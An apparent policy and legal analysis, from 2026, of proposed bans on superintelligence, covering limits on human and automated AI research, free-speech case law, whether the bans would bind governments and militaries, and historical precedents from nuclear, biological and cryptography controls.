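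But researchers can discover important methods on small machines. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 could repeat that run in about 16 hours. Earlier failed attempts took additional computing, but the whole project was tiny by 2026 standards.

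In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation researchers had needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or with a cluster of eight H100s. Under the MIRI draft, projects that small would need neither approval nor a monitored site. However, Barnett counted every innovation equally, so the half that needed little computation may have produced much less than half of the progress.

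*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent...* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. They could in one version of the paper's model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of leading AI models. The evidence therefore suggests that a limit on chips would slow research without stopping it. That might be enough for a pause of a few years, but a ban meant to last for decades would probably need some limit on research too.

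### The MIRI draft's restricted research

The MIRI draft would restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes:

- training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing needed to build it
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to evade the limits on training compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
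- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chip research is on the list because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. A simpler manufacturing method could also let someone produce unregistered chips.

An international office would divide restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let officials monitor and review it, but they would have to stop "banned" work. The office would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could move it as the field changed. A single country could give these tasks to its AI regulator. Advance rulings would help researchers interpret words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". But publishing a detailed list of banned methods would show rogue developers which ones were promising.

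Governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying tools for it. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the rules by dividing a project among several countries. If a country copied the list into its criminal law, a lecturer could commit a crime by describing a new training method to students.

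Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities. Officials would find it hard to judge in advance whether a project would do so. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, so an official at the time could easily have approved the research as work on a translation program.

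Each country would have an agency to enforce the rules. It would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is restricted, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Officials could interview current and former researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center funded peaceful work by former Soviet weapons scientists to give them less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers would cost more. Paying 5,000 of them $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year.

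### The UK ban on automated research

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill would leave most human research alone but ban automated AI research and development. The home secretary would have to list it as an "ASI precursor accelerant", meaning a scientific or technical objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. A minister could add other accelerants with Parliament's approval, so a later government could extend the ban to human research on more efficient training.

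The fear behind this ban is that AI systems could speed up their own improvement. A company can hire only so many good researchers, but it can run thousands of copies of a model day and night. If those copies design a better model, the company can use it to design the next one.

The draft defines automated research as enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. The research could involve choosing hypotheses, designing or training models, producing training data, changing how a program rewards a model, managing whole projects, or designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it meets both of these conditions:

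- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No person specified or approved these before each material stage.

| Case | Does the system influence the design or method? | Did a person approve it in advance? | Material autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer designs an experiment and a model writes the code | Slightly | Yes | No |
| A model proposes ten experiments and a researcher chooses one | Yes | Yes | No |
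| A model experiments for three days and changes its methods as it learns | Yes | No | Yes |
| A researcher approves every plan without reading it | Yes | Yes, in form | Probably not |

The last case is a loophole. The draft's test for precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the draft doesn't repeat those words here, so a company could hire someone to click "approve" several hundred times a day. Parliament could close the loophole by requiring that the person understand the plan and have time to reject it.

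The draft also doesn't make clear whether using an automated researcher is a crime, or only building one. It bans activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant, which it defines as the objective of *enabling* AI systems to do research. This clearly covers a team building such a system, but a company that bought a finished one and used it could argue that it wasn't enabling anything. If that argument failed, the company would face the same penalties as for developing superintelligence.

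#### Applying the test to the laboratories

The leading laboratories published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI carries out, though they didn't design these figures for this test. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. That share is substantial, but it doesn't establish material autonomy, since engineers may have chosen the design before Claude wrote the code.

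Anthropic gave a more relevant figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It said Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is only a rough guide. This work meets the first condition if Claude chose the methods. It meets the second if the people supervising it only reviewed the results and didn't approve the design in advance. If Anthropic did all its research in Britain, as much as a quarter of it might therefore be illegal, or almost none if people approved each stage before it began.

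OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company emphasized that people still set its research priorities. That would meet the draft's requirement that people control the agenda, but not that they control the designs and methods, which the system might change several times during a long task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, but intervening to correct a mistake is different from approving a plan beforehand.

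OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A team working toward that goal in Britain could be guilty long before it succeeded, because the draft covers attempts to enable such research. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be the most exposed company.

The UK draft would also cover poor research, because the offense depends only on who made the decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A company could commit the offense with research like this without bringing superintelligence any closer. Supporters of the ban could answer that the law has to apply before the research becomes good. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Anthropic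 has already warned that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement.

The US bill also targets AI that builds better AI. According to The Standard, it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar doesn't mention any limit on human research into better methods. During the pause, researchers could keep testing new methods on smaller models, but not on any above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

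### Legal tools that already exist

Governments can refuse to pay for research more easily than they can ban it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government limit what doctors said to patients in a program the government funded. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that the government can't use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded program. A university could therefore accept a grant with conditions and do the restricted research with private money. Funding conditions would hardly affect the leading AI companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024.

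Publication review, the checking of papers for dangerous details before release, can begin voluntarily. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. The following year, American physicists agreed to withhold their papers. The missing papers alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge work on a bomb.

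AI companies already hold back some research for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025) that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months. Such delays make it harder for others to copy a method, but the company that discovered it can still use it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is more forceful. It lets US agencies order patent applicants not to disclose their inventions, and in some cases not to use them. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, and agencies have issued hundreds on cryptography over the decades. The law affects only patent applicants, so an AI company that feared an order could keep its method as a trade secret instead.

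US export law also restricts sharing technical knowledge. If an engineer shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, and the employer may need a license. This "deemed export" rule doesn't apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents, so it doesn't limit what two American engineers can tell each other. It also exempts published information and most university research intended for publication.

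The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 comes closest to what the MIRI draft proposes. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons or weapons material is "restricted data", which lawyers call "born secret", as soon as it exists. This applies even if a private citizen works it out alone, unless the government decides that releasing it is safe. Congress could pass a similar rule for AI, but the government controlled most nuclear knowledge in 1946, whereas thousands of engineers already know how to train large models. A new rule could therefore cover only later discoveries. Engineers would also have to recognize when a small change to a program was important enough to be secret.

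#### The bill against research with China

Sen. Josh Hawley proposed a different kind of restriction in January 2025. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) would bar Americans from doing AI research in China, or for or with Chinese companies, universities or government bodies. It would also bar them from transferring information about AI research directly to or from China. Violators would face large fines and lose federal grants.

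The bill's definition of AI covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", including an ordinary spreadsheet. An American professor could break the law by emailing comments on a crop-forecasting program to a colleague at a Beijing university. Reading the colleague's paper on a Chinese website might also count as a transfer from China.

S. 321 would do little to prevent superintelligence, because it restricts research based on the partner's nationality rather than the danger of the research. An American laboratory could still run any experiment at home. But American and Chinese safety researchers could no longer work together, which would make it harder to prepare the kind of agreement that Scher and colleagues want the two countries to lead.

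### Free speech in American courts

The First Amendment protects a scientist's right to publish much more clearly than the right to experiment. Three cases, one on the hydrogen bomb and two on encryption, show how far a ban on AI research could legally go.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources, but the government argued that the information was restricted data wherever he had found it. The judge accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked it because it might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner and because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

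The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar details. The magazine then published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The government can cite the case as an example, but a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts. The government would also have a harder time showing that a paper on AI training would cause direct and immediate harm, since someone would still have to gather the chips and build the model.

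Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court ruled 2–1 in his favor. It held that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to a prompt court decision. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent.

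*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course, but federal export rules restricted this. A lower court ruled that source code had little First Amendment protection because it was mainly a tool. The appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code can also make a computer do something, the government may regulate it to serve an important interest, such as national security, if it can show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this standard.

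These decisions leave Congress much freer to restrict experiments than to restrict papers. Requiring a license to test new training methods on more than a hundred chips would regulate the use of machines, whatever the researcher believed or wrote. Courts would almost certainly demand a much stronger justification for a law against describing the results, because it would target the content of speech. The UK's ban on automated research would also be fairly easy to defend in America, since it mainly concerns what people let machines do.

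Sharing code falls between the two. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that forbade a website to post a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Prosecutors could use the same argument against someone who released ready-to-run software for an illegal training method, but it would help them much less against someone who explained the method in English. A mathematician who worked out a better algorithm without running any program would be the hardest to prosecute.

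In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. But the Court stressed that Americans could still say whatever they liked independently of those groups. Under this decision, courts are more likely to uphold S. 321's ban on working with Chinese institutions than a ban on Americans sharing algorithms with each other.

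British courts would give Parliament more freedom. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on speech for national security if they are necessary and proportionate. Even so, Parliament has protected science in the Export Control Act 2002, which lets ministers restrict communication in the ordinary course of scientific research only as far as necessary.

### How earlier research limits fared

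**Human cloning.** The UK Parliament banned reproductive cloning in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that existing law didn't cover it, and set a maximum sentence of ten years. Researchers could still get licenses to clone embryos for medical study. The US Congress never passed a ban and mostly relied on withholding federal money. A team in Oregon still made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby. The laws may be only part of the reason, since cloned animals often die young or have serious defects, and few people would pay to risk that for a child. By contrast, better AI can be worth billions of dollars to the company that discovers it.

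In **gain-of-function research**, scientists give a virus new abilities, for example to learn whether it could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams showed how to make bird flu spread between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details, but it changed its mind after the papers were revised, and both journals published them in 2012. The Dutch government required one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, to get an export license before he sent his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one.

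The US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review. Agencies sent only a handful of projects to the reviewers, partly because they had to judge for themselves which projects qualified. In 2022 Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and the National Institutes of Health complained that the university should have consulted it. The university answered that it hadn't used federal money for the experiments. President Trump ordered another halt in funding in May 2025. Officials enforcing an AI research ban would face similar arguments over definitions, and withholding federal money wouldn't stop companies that don't need it.

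**Cryptography.** In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years over US export rules, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the rules didn't restrict books. The rules did make American companies sell weaker encryption abroad for years, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Cryptography research needed only ordinary computers, foreign programmers could do it too, and businesses wanted the results, all of which is partly true of AI research.

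Secrecy didn't prevent rediscovery either. In 1973, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who knew nothing of his work, published the same method in 1977.

Scientists sometimes accept limits they help to write. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as copying genes from very dangerous microbes. The US government turned their guidelines into conditions for funding and relaxed them as the work proved safer than expected. AI researchers might accept a pause on similar terms, but would be less likely to accept a ban with no clear end.

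### Whether officials could detect forbidden research

Scher and colleagues think monitoring could work because few people are capable of advancing the most powerful AI. They estimate that the number of people to monitor worldwide would grow quickly if the law covered more of the field.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 |
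| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions |

A government could afford to interview the first two groups. If a team of two officials held two interviews a day for 220 days a year, 12 teams could interview all 5,000 researchers each year. Interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would take about 160 teams. But an interviewer can't easily tell whether a researcher is hiding an idea, and some discoveries will come from people who aren't yet on any list.

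A large secret project would leave other evidence, because it would need chips and staff, and any employee might report it. Officials could also examine the training code used at monitored sites. Under the MIRI plan, developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar one would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Inspectors could also compare a model's abilities with those of older models trained with the same amount of computation. An unexplained improvement would give them a reason to ask how the developer achieved it.

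Small projects are much harder to notice. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without attracting attention. In biology, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui worked with a small team largely in secret before announcing in 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born.

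Automation could make secret AI research harder to detect. If one person can direct hundreds of AI agents, fewer people know about the project and could report it. This gives drafters a reason to restrict automated research even if they don't restrict human researchers. The agents still need chips, so a large group of them might appear in a cloud provider's records. Officials would then have to find out what the agents were working on, which is harder than recognizing a training run.

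A country acting alone could begin by requiring a license to test new training methods on registered chips. This would avoid most of the free speech problem and cover the discoveries that depend on large models. It would miss people working on paper or on a home computer, but officials could find them only through surveillance far more intrusive than the interviews Scher and colleagues propose.

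## Binding government and military programs

A military laboratory could do research that a ban forbids to companies and classify it so that few outsiders would know. The officials who enforce the ban would work for the same government, and their superiors might want the forbidden system. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the ban covers the state and who can inspect secret programs for compliance.

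### What the US government wants

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He seems to use the term for AI in general, so the speech is weak evidence that he wants a system the US bill would outlaw. It is better evidence that he wouldn't enforce the bill against his own agencies.

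Trump also announced plans for a federal AI Force and an AI czar to lead the government's AI policy, ExecutiveGov reported. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as czar, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton therefore leads AI policy while overseeing spy agencies that have strong reasons to want powerful AI.

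The armed forces already buy frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The administration's AI Action Plan says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a bill summary from Sen. Slotkin's office, quotes that line. Although the bill would limit military AI, the summary also calls for the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale".

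None of this amounts to a government project to build superintelligence, but in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something close, a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Such a program would probably rely on private companies, because they own the largest data centers and employ most of the leading researchers.

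The law couldn't depend on those companies to refuse the work. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon might use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic, labeled the company a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to cut ties with it, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. Anthropic sued, but other companies have seen that refusing can lose them federal business.

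Members of Congress have made several proposals on how the military uses AI. The Senate's draft defense authorization bill would essentially forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). In June, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (D-N.Y.) introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Axios reported that Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed had prepared another bill, on how the Pentagon acquires and tests advanced AI. Rules on how the military uses AI can prevent terrible decisions, but they wouldn't stop a defense laboratory from training a superintelligence to break codes or plan logistics.

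### Whom the two bills would bind

The US and UK bills would treat a company much the same whether it worked for private customers or the military. They are less clear about the government's own staff.

| Who does the work | US bill | ControlAI's draft of the UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| A company under a military contract | Covered, unless the text exempts it | Covered |
| A government scientist | Unclear | Ban applies, and prison probably does too |
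| A government department | Doubtful | Ban applies, but fines and inspections probably don't |

#### "No person or entity"

The September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, and the later release in the Orlando Advocate uses the same phrase. Neither mentions federal agencies, contractors or the armed forces.

The Supreme Court normally presumes that "person" in a federal law doesn't include the federal government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), it applied this presumption to stop the Postal Service from using a procedure that let a "person" challenge a patent. "Entity" is broader and could include an army laboratory. But the sponsors would subject entities to the corporate death penalty, which means dissolving them. A court can't dissolve the Air Force, so a judge might decide that "entity"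 means only private organizations.

Accounts of the bill by Stan and Tom's Guide support that reading. They describe charters for companies and prison terms for company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals". A colonel is not a company decision-maker and might not count as an unaffiliated individual.

Sanders and Casar could remove the doubt by naming the government, as Congress did in 1992. That year, the Supreme Court held in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that Ohio couldn't fine the department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress hadn't clearly allowed such fines. Later that year, Congress allowed them and changed the hazardous waste law so that "person" included every federal department and agency. Sanders and Casar could also borrow wording from a bill on military AI before the U.S. Congress, which covers AI "designed, tested, developed, procured, deployed,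 or used by, on behalf of, or shared with" the Defense Department. The phrase "on behalf of" would include contractors, and "shared with" would include a model that a company lent to the military for free.

The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and control their funding, so a president would have a weak argument that Congress can't limit the commander in chief in this way. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion in the case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

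But presidents don't always wait for a court to agree with them. A 1934 law said that "no person" could intercept and disclose telephone calls without permission, and in *Nardone v. United States* (1937) the Supreme Court held that the law covered federal agents. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt secretly authorized wiretaps on suspected spies anyway. He wrote that the Court could not have meant its ruling to apply to grave matters of national defense. Later presidents continued the practice.

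Prosecutors would be unlikely to intervene, since the president can dismiss the attorney general and pardon anyone who commits a federal crime. Officials would still take some risk, because prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, and a new administration could prosecute officials whom the last president hadn't pardoned.

#### The Crown in the British draft

In British law, the Crown means central government, including the armed forces and the intelligence services. An Act of Parliament binds the Crown only if the Act states this or necessarily implies it. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a prisoner complained that people were ignoring the ban on smoking in public places. The Supreme Court held that the ban didn't apply in state-run prisons, because Parliament hadn't stated that it bound the Crown, though it had done so for another part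 of the same Act.

ControlAI's draft has the same pattern. Part 2, which contains the ban, and Part 3, which covers precursors, each include a clause binding the Crown. Part 4, which contains the inspections, the orders to stop and the penalties, has no such clause. After *Black*, a court would probably conclude that Part 4 doesn't bind the government. The Ministry of Defence would have to obey the ban, but it could turn away an inspector or ignore a suspension notice without paying a fine.

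It is less clear whether government scientists could be imprisoned. As individuals, they can commit the offense in Part 2, but the prison sentence is in Part 4. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), a court held that a speed limit for steam engines didn't apply to a driver on army business, because the law didn't bind the Crown. A scientist could make the same argument about the prison sentence. Prosecutors would answer that applying the ban to the Crown would be pointless if nobody who worked for it could be punished, and a judge would probably agree.

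The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a more carefully drafted model. Its safety duties and inspection powers bind the Crown. Its penalties don't, but the Act expressly applies them to people in public service. When three army reservists died after a training march in Wales in 2013, the safety regulator could investigate the Ministry of Defence but not prosecute it. The regulator instead issued a formal censure, which carries no fine. A censure may embarrass a ministry into improving its training, but it would be a poor remedy for a secret superintelligence project.

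In *M v Home Office* (1993), the House of Lords held that judges can issue binding orders against ministers, and it found the home secretary in contempt for disobeying one. A judge could therefore order the defence secretary to stop a project, if somebody found out about it and brought a case. Unlike many British security laws, the draft doesn't require the attorney general's consent for a prosecution. Even a campaign group could start one, but the director of public prosecutions could take the case over and drop it.

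The draft would also have the home secretary authorize every inspection. The home secretary is the wrong person for this job because they are responsible for MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and sit in cabinet with the ministers responsible for the armed forces and the other intelligence services. Parliament could instead put the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff already check how the intelligence services use their surveillance powers, in charge of inspecting government sites. It should also add a clause binding the Crown to Part 4, if the version that Sobel presented lacks one.

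In another respect, the draft is stricter on the government than its supporters may have intended, because it has no exception for national security. GCHQ breaks into foreign computers as part of its work. If its engineers set out to make an AI system materially better at doing this by itself, they would be committing a crime under Part 2 by improving a precursor skill. Ministers would almost certainly demand an exception before supporting the bill.

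### The European exemption

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company builds them. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If a system also has civilian uses, the Act applies to it.

The exemption makes some sense in a law that mostly sets safety standards for products, since armies have their own procedures for testing equipment. In a ban on superintelligence, it would leave out the projects that are hardest to detect. A developer could also continue forbidden work by taking a defense contract and keeping its model off the civilian market. If legislators want to give the military some freedom, they should exempt particular activities, such as using AI to guide a missile defense battery, and apply the ban to everyone.

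### How well legislatures have controlled secret programs

Congress can forbid agencies to spend money on a particular activity, and this has sometimes worked. In 1993 it banned research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The ban lasted ten years, until Congress repealed it at the Bush administration's request. It was probably easier to enforce because only a few laboratories could design such a weapon and the United States had already stopped testing nuclear weapons.

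Money for a computing project is easier to hide. In 2003 Congress stopped paying for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, but a classified part of the law let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence. Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) that several of the project's tools had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency (NSA) under new names.

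A training run could also be too cheap to notice in a budget. At $2 an hour for each H100, a 100-day run at the US bill's threshold would cost about $14 million. American intelligence agencies had a combined budget of about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024, so even a run 100 times larger would take only 1.3 percent of it. Auditors would have a better chance of finding the chips than the spending, so the national register should include military clusters, with their locations in a classified section if necessary.

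Agencies can also get help without spending public money. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua. White House staff then supported the rebels with money from foreign governments and from secret arms sales to Iran. An AI company could similarly lend an agency chips or a model. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. A spending ban should therefore cover gifts and loans as well as purchases.

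#### What the committees learn

By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed", but he can limit briefings on the most sensitive operations to a few congressional leaders. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting some Americans' communications without warrants. Sen. Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members who knew of the program, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate it without his staff. A senator secretly briefed on an AI training run would have the same trouble evaluating it.

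The Pentagon puts some of its most secret work in special access programs, which require permission beyond a security clearance. It must normally tell Congress's defense committees 30 days before starting a new one. The defense secretary can waive the full reports, and then only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the information. Congress could forbid this waiver for any program that trains AI above a set amount of compute, and require the Pentagon to brief committee staff who understand the technology.

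The 2026 defense act already requires regular reports on military AI to the congressional defense committees. The reports must describe particular weapons systems, the reasons for them and their expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act also bans Chinese and Russian AI systems such as DeepSeek. A limit on the military's own models would be much more intrusive, but it could use the same reporting system.

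Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has less power than its American counterparts. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the treatment of detainees early because the government wouldn't let it question many of the officers involved. Under ControlAI's draft, the committee would receive the government's full emergency plans for superintelligence. The draft doesn't entitle it to the secret annex of the annual report on international risks, or to any report on whether the government itself is obeying the ban.

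#### Inspectors general, courts and whistleblowers

Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within. They have more technical staff than a congressional committee and can demand internal records. But the defense secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, though the secretary must tell Congress, and the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the one at the Pentagon. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but didn't reinstate them.

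Congress could instead have the Government Accountability Office inspect the chips. The office works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. But its auditors couldn't order an agency to switch the chips off, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove.

Even a law that expressly binds the military may be unenforceable in an ordinary court when the evidence is secret. In the 1990s, former workers at the Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, claimed that the military had burned toxic waste there in open pits. The waste law covered federal agencies, but President Clinton exempted the base from having to disclose classified information. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), an appeals court dismissed the workers' claims because the case couldn't continue without revealing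 state secrets.

A special court would have fewer difficulties. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears classified applications for surveillance in private. In 2011 it ruled that part of an NSA program violated the Constitution, and the agency changed the program. But the court depended on the government for its facts, and the NSA had given it a misleading description of the program for years. A court for AI projects would therefore need its own technical experts with access to the machines.

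Employees of a government program may be the first to know that it violates the ban. In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. The congressional intelligence committees learned of it because the inspector general told them it existed. A ban should let employees with evidence of a forbidden project go directly to the committees, without waiting for an official's permission.

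British intelligence officers would take a greater risk. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, they commit a crime if they reveal anything about their work without authority, and in *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords held that they can't argue in their defence that the disclosure was in the public interest. The immunity in ControlAI's draft doesn't extend to that Act. Parliament would have to state that reporting a breach of the ban to the designated authority is always lawful.

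### What happened to biological weapons programs

A government can end a weapons program without waiting for its rivals. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defense. Three months later, he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military destroyed its stockpiles by 1973, and part of its main research center, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory.

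Nixon had an easier task in renouncing biological weapons than a president would have in banning superintelligence. Many officers doubted that germs were useful in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Few generals would doubt the military value of a machine that could outthink an enemy.

In 1975, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison despite the order, enough to kill thousands of people. Model weights would be even easier to keep, because someone could copy them without anything going missing.

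The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make drugs and vaccines. The program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

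The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet government was left to check its own compliance. Soviet citizens had no independent court, legislature or press to which they could report the program. Democracies have all three, which should make an AI project on that scale harder to conceal. But AI research needs far fewer people, and the same data center could also serve a civilian purpose, so investigators might find much less evidence.

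### Whether to allow defensive research

Military officials would argue that they need to study superintelligence to defend against it. They would want to know how to recognize a superintelligence built by another country or a criminal group, how it might attack and how to shut it down. Bans on other weapons usually include an exception for defensive research, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for work on vaccines.

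Critics would reply that this exception could make the rule meaningless, because a builder can call almost any weapon defensive. American officials came close to doing so in the 1990s. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, The New York Times, 2001) reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat, and the factory made only harmless microbes. But government lawyers disagreed about whether the bomb was legal, and the United States would probably have accused a rival of cheating for doing the same.

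The critics' argument is stronger for superintelligence than for germs. A laboratory can develop a vaccine with a tiny sample of anthrax kept in a sealed room. But even one working copy of a superintelligence would be the danger that the ban exists to prevent, and building it for defense wouldn't make it easier to control.

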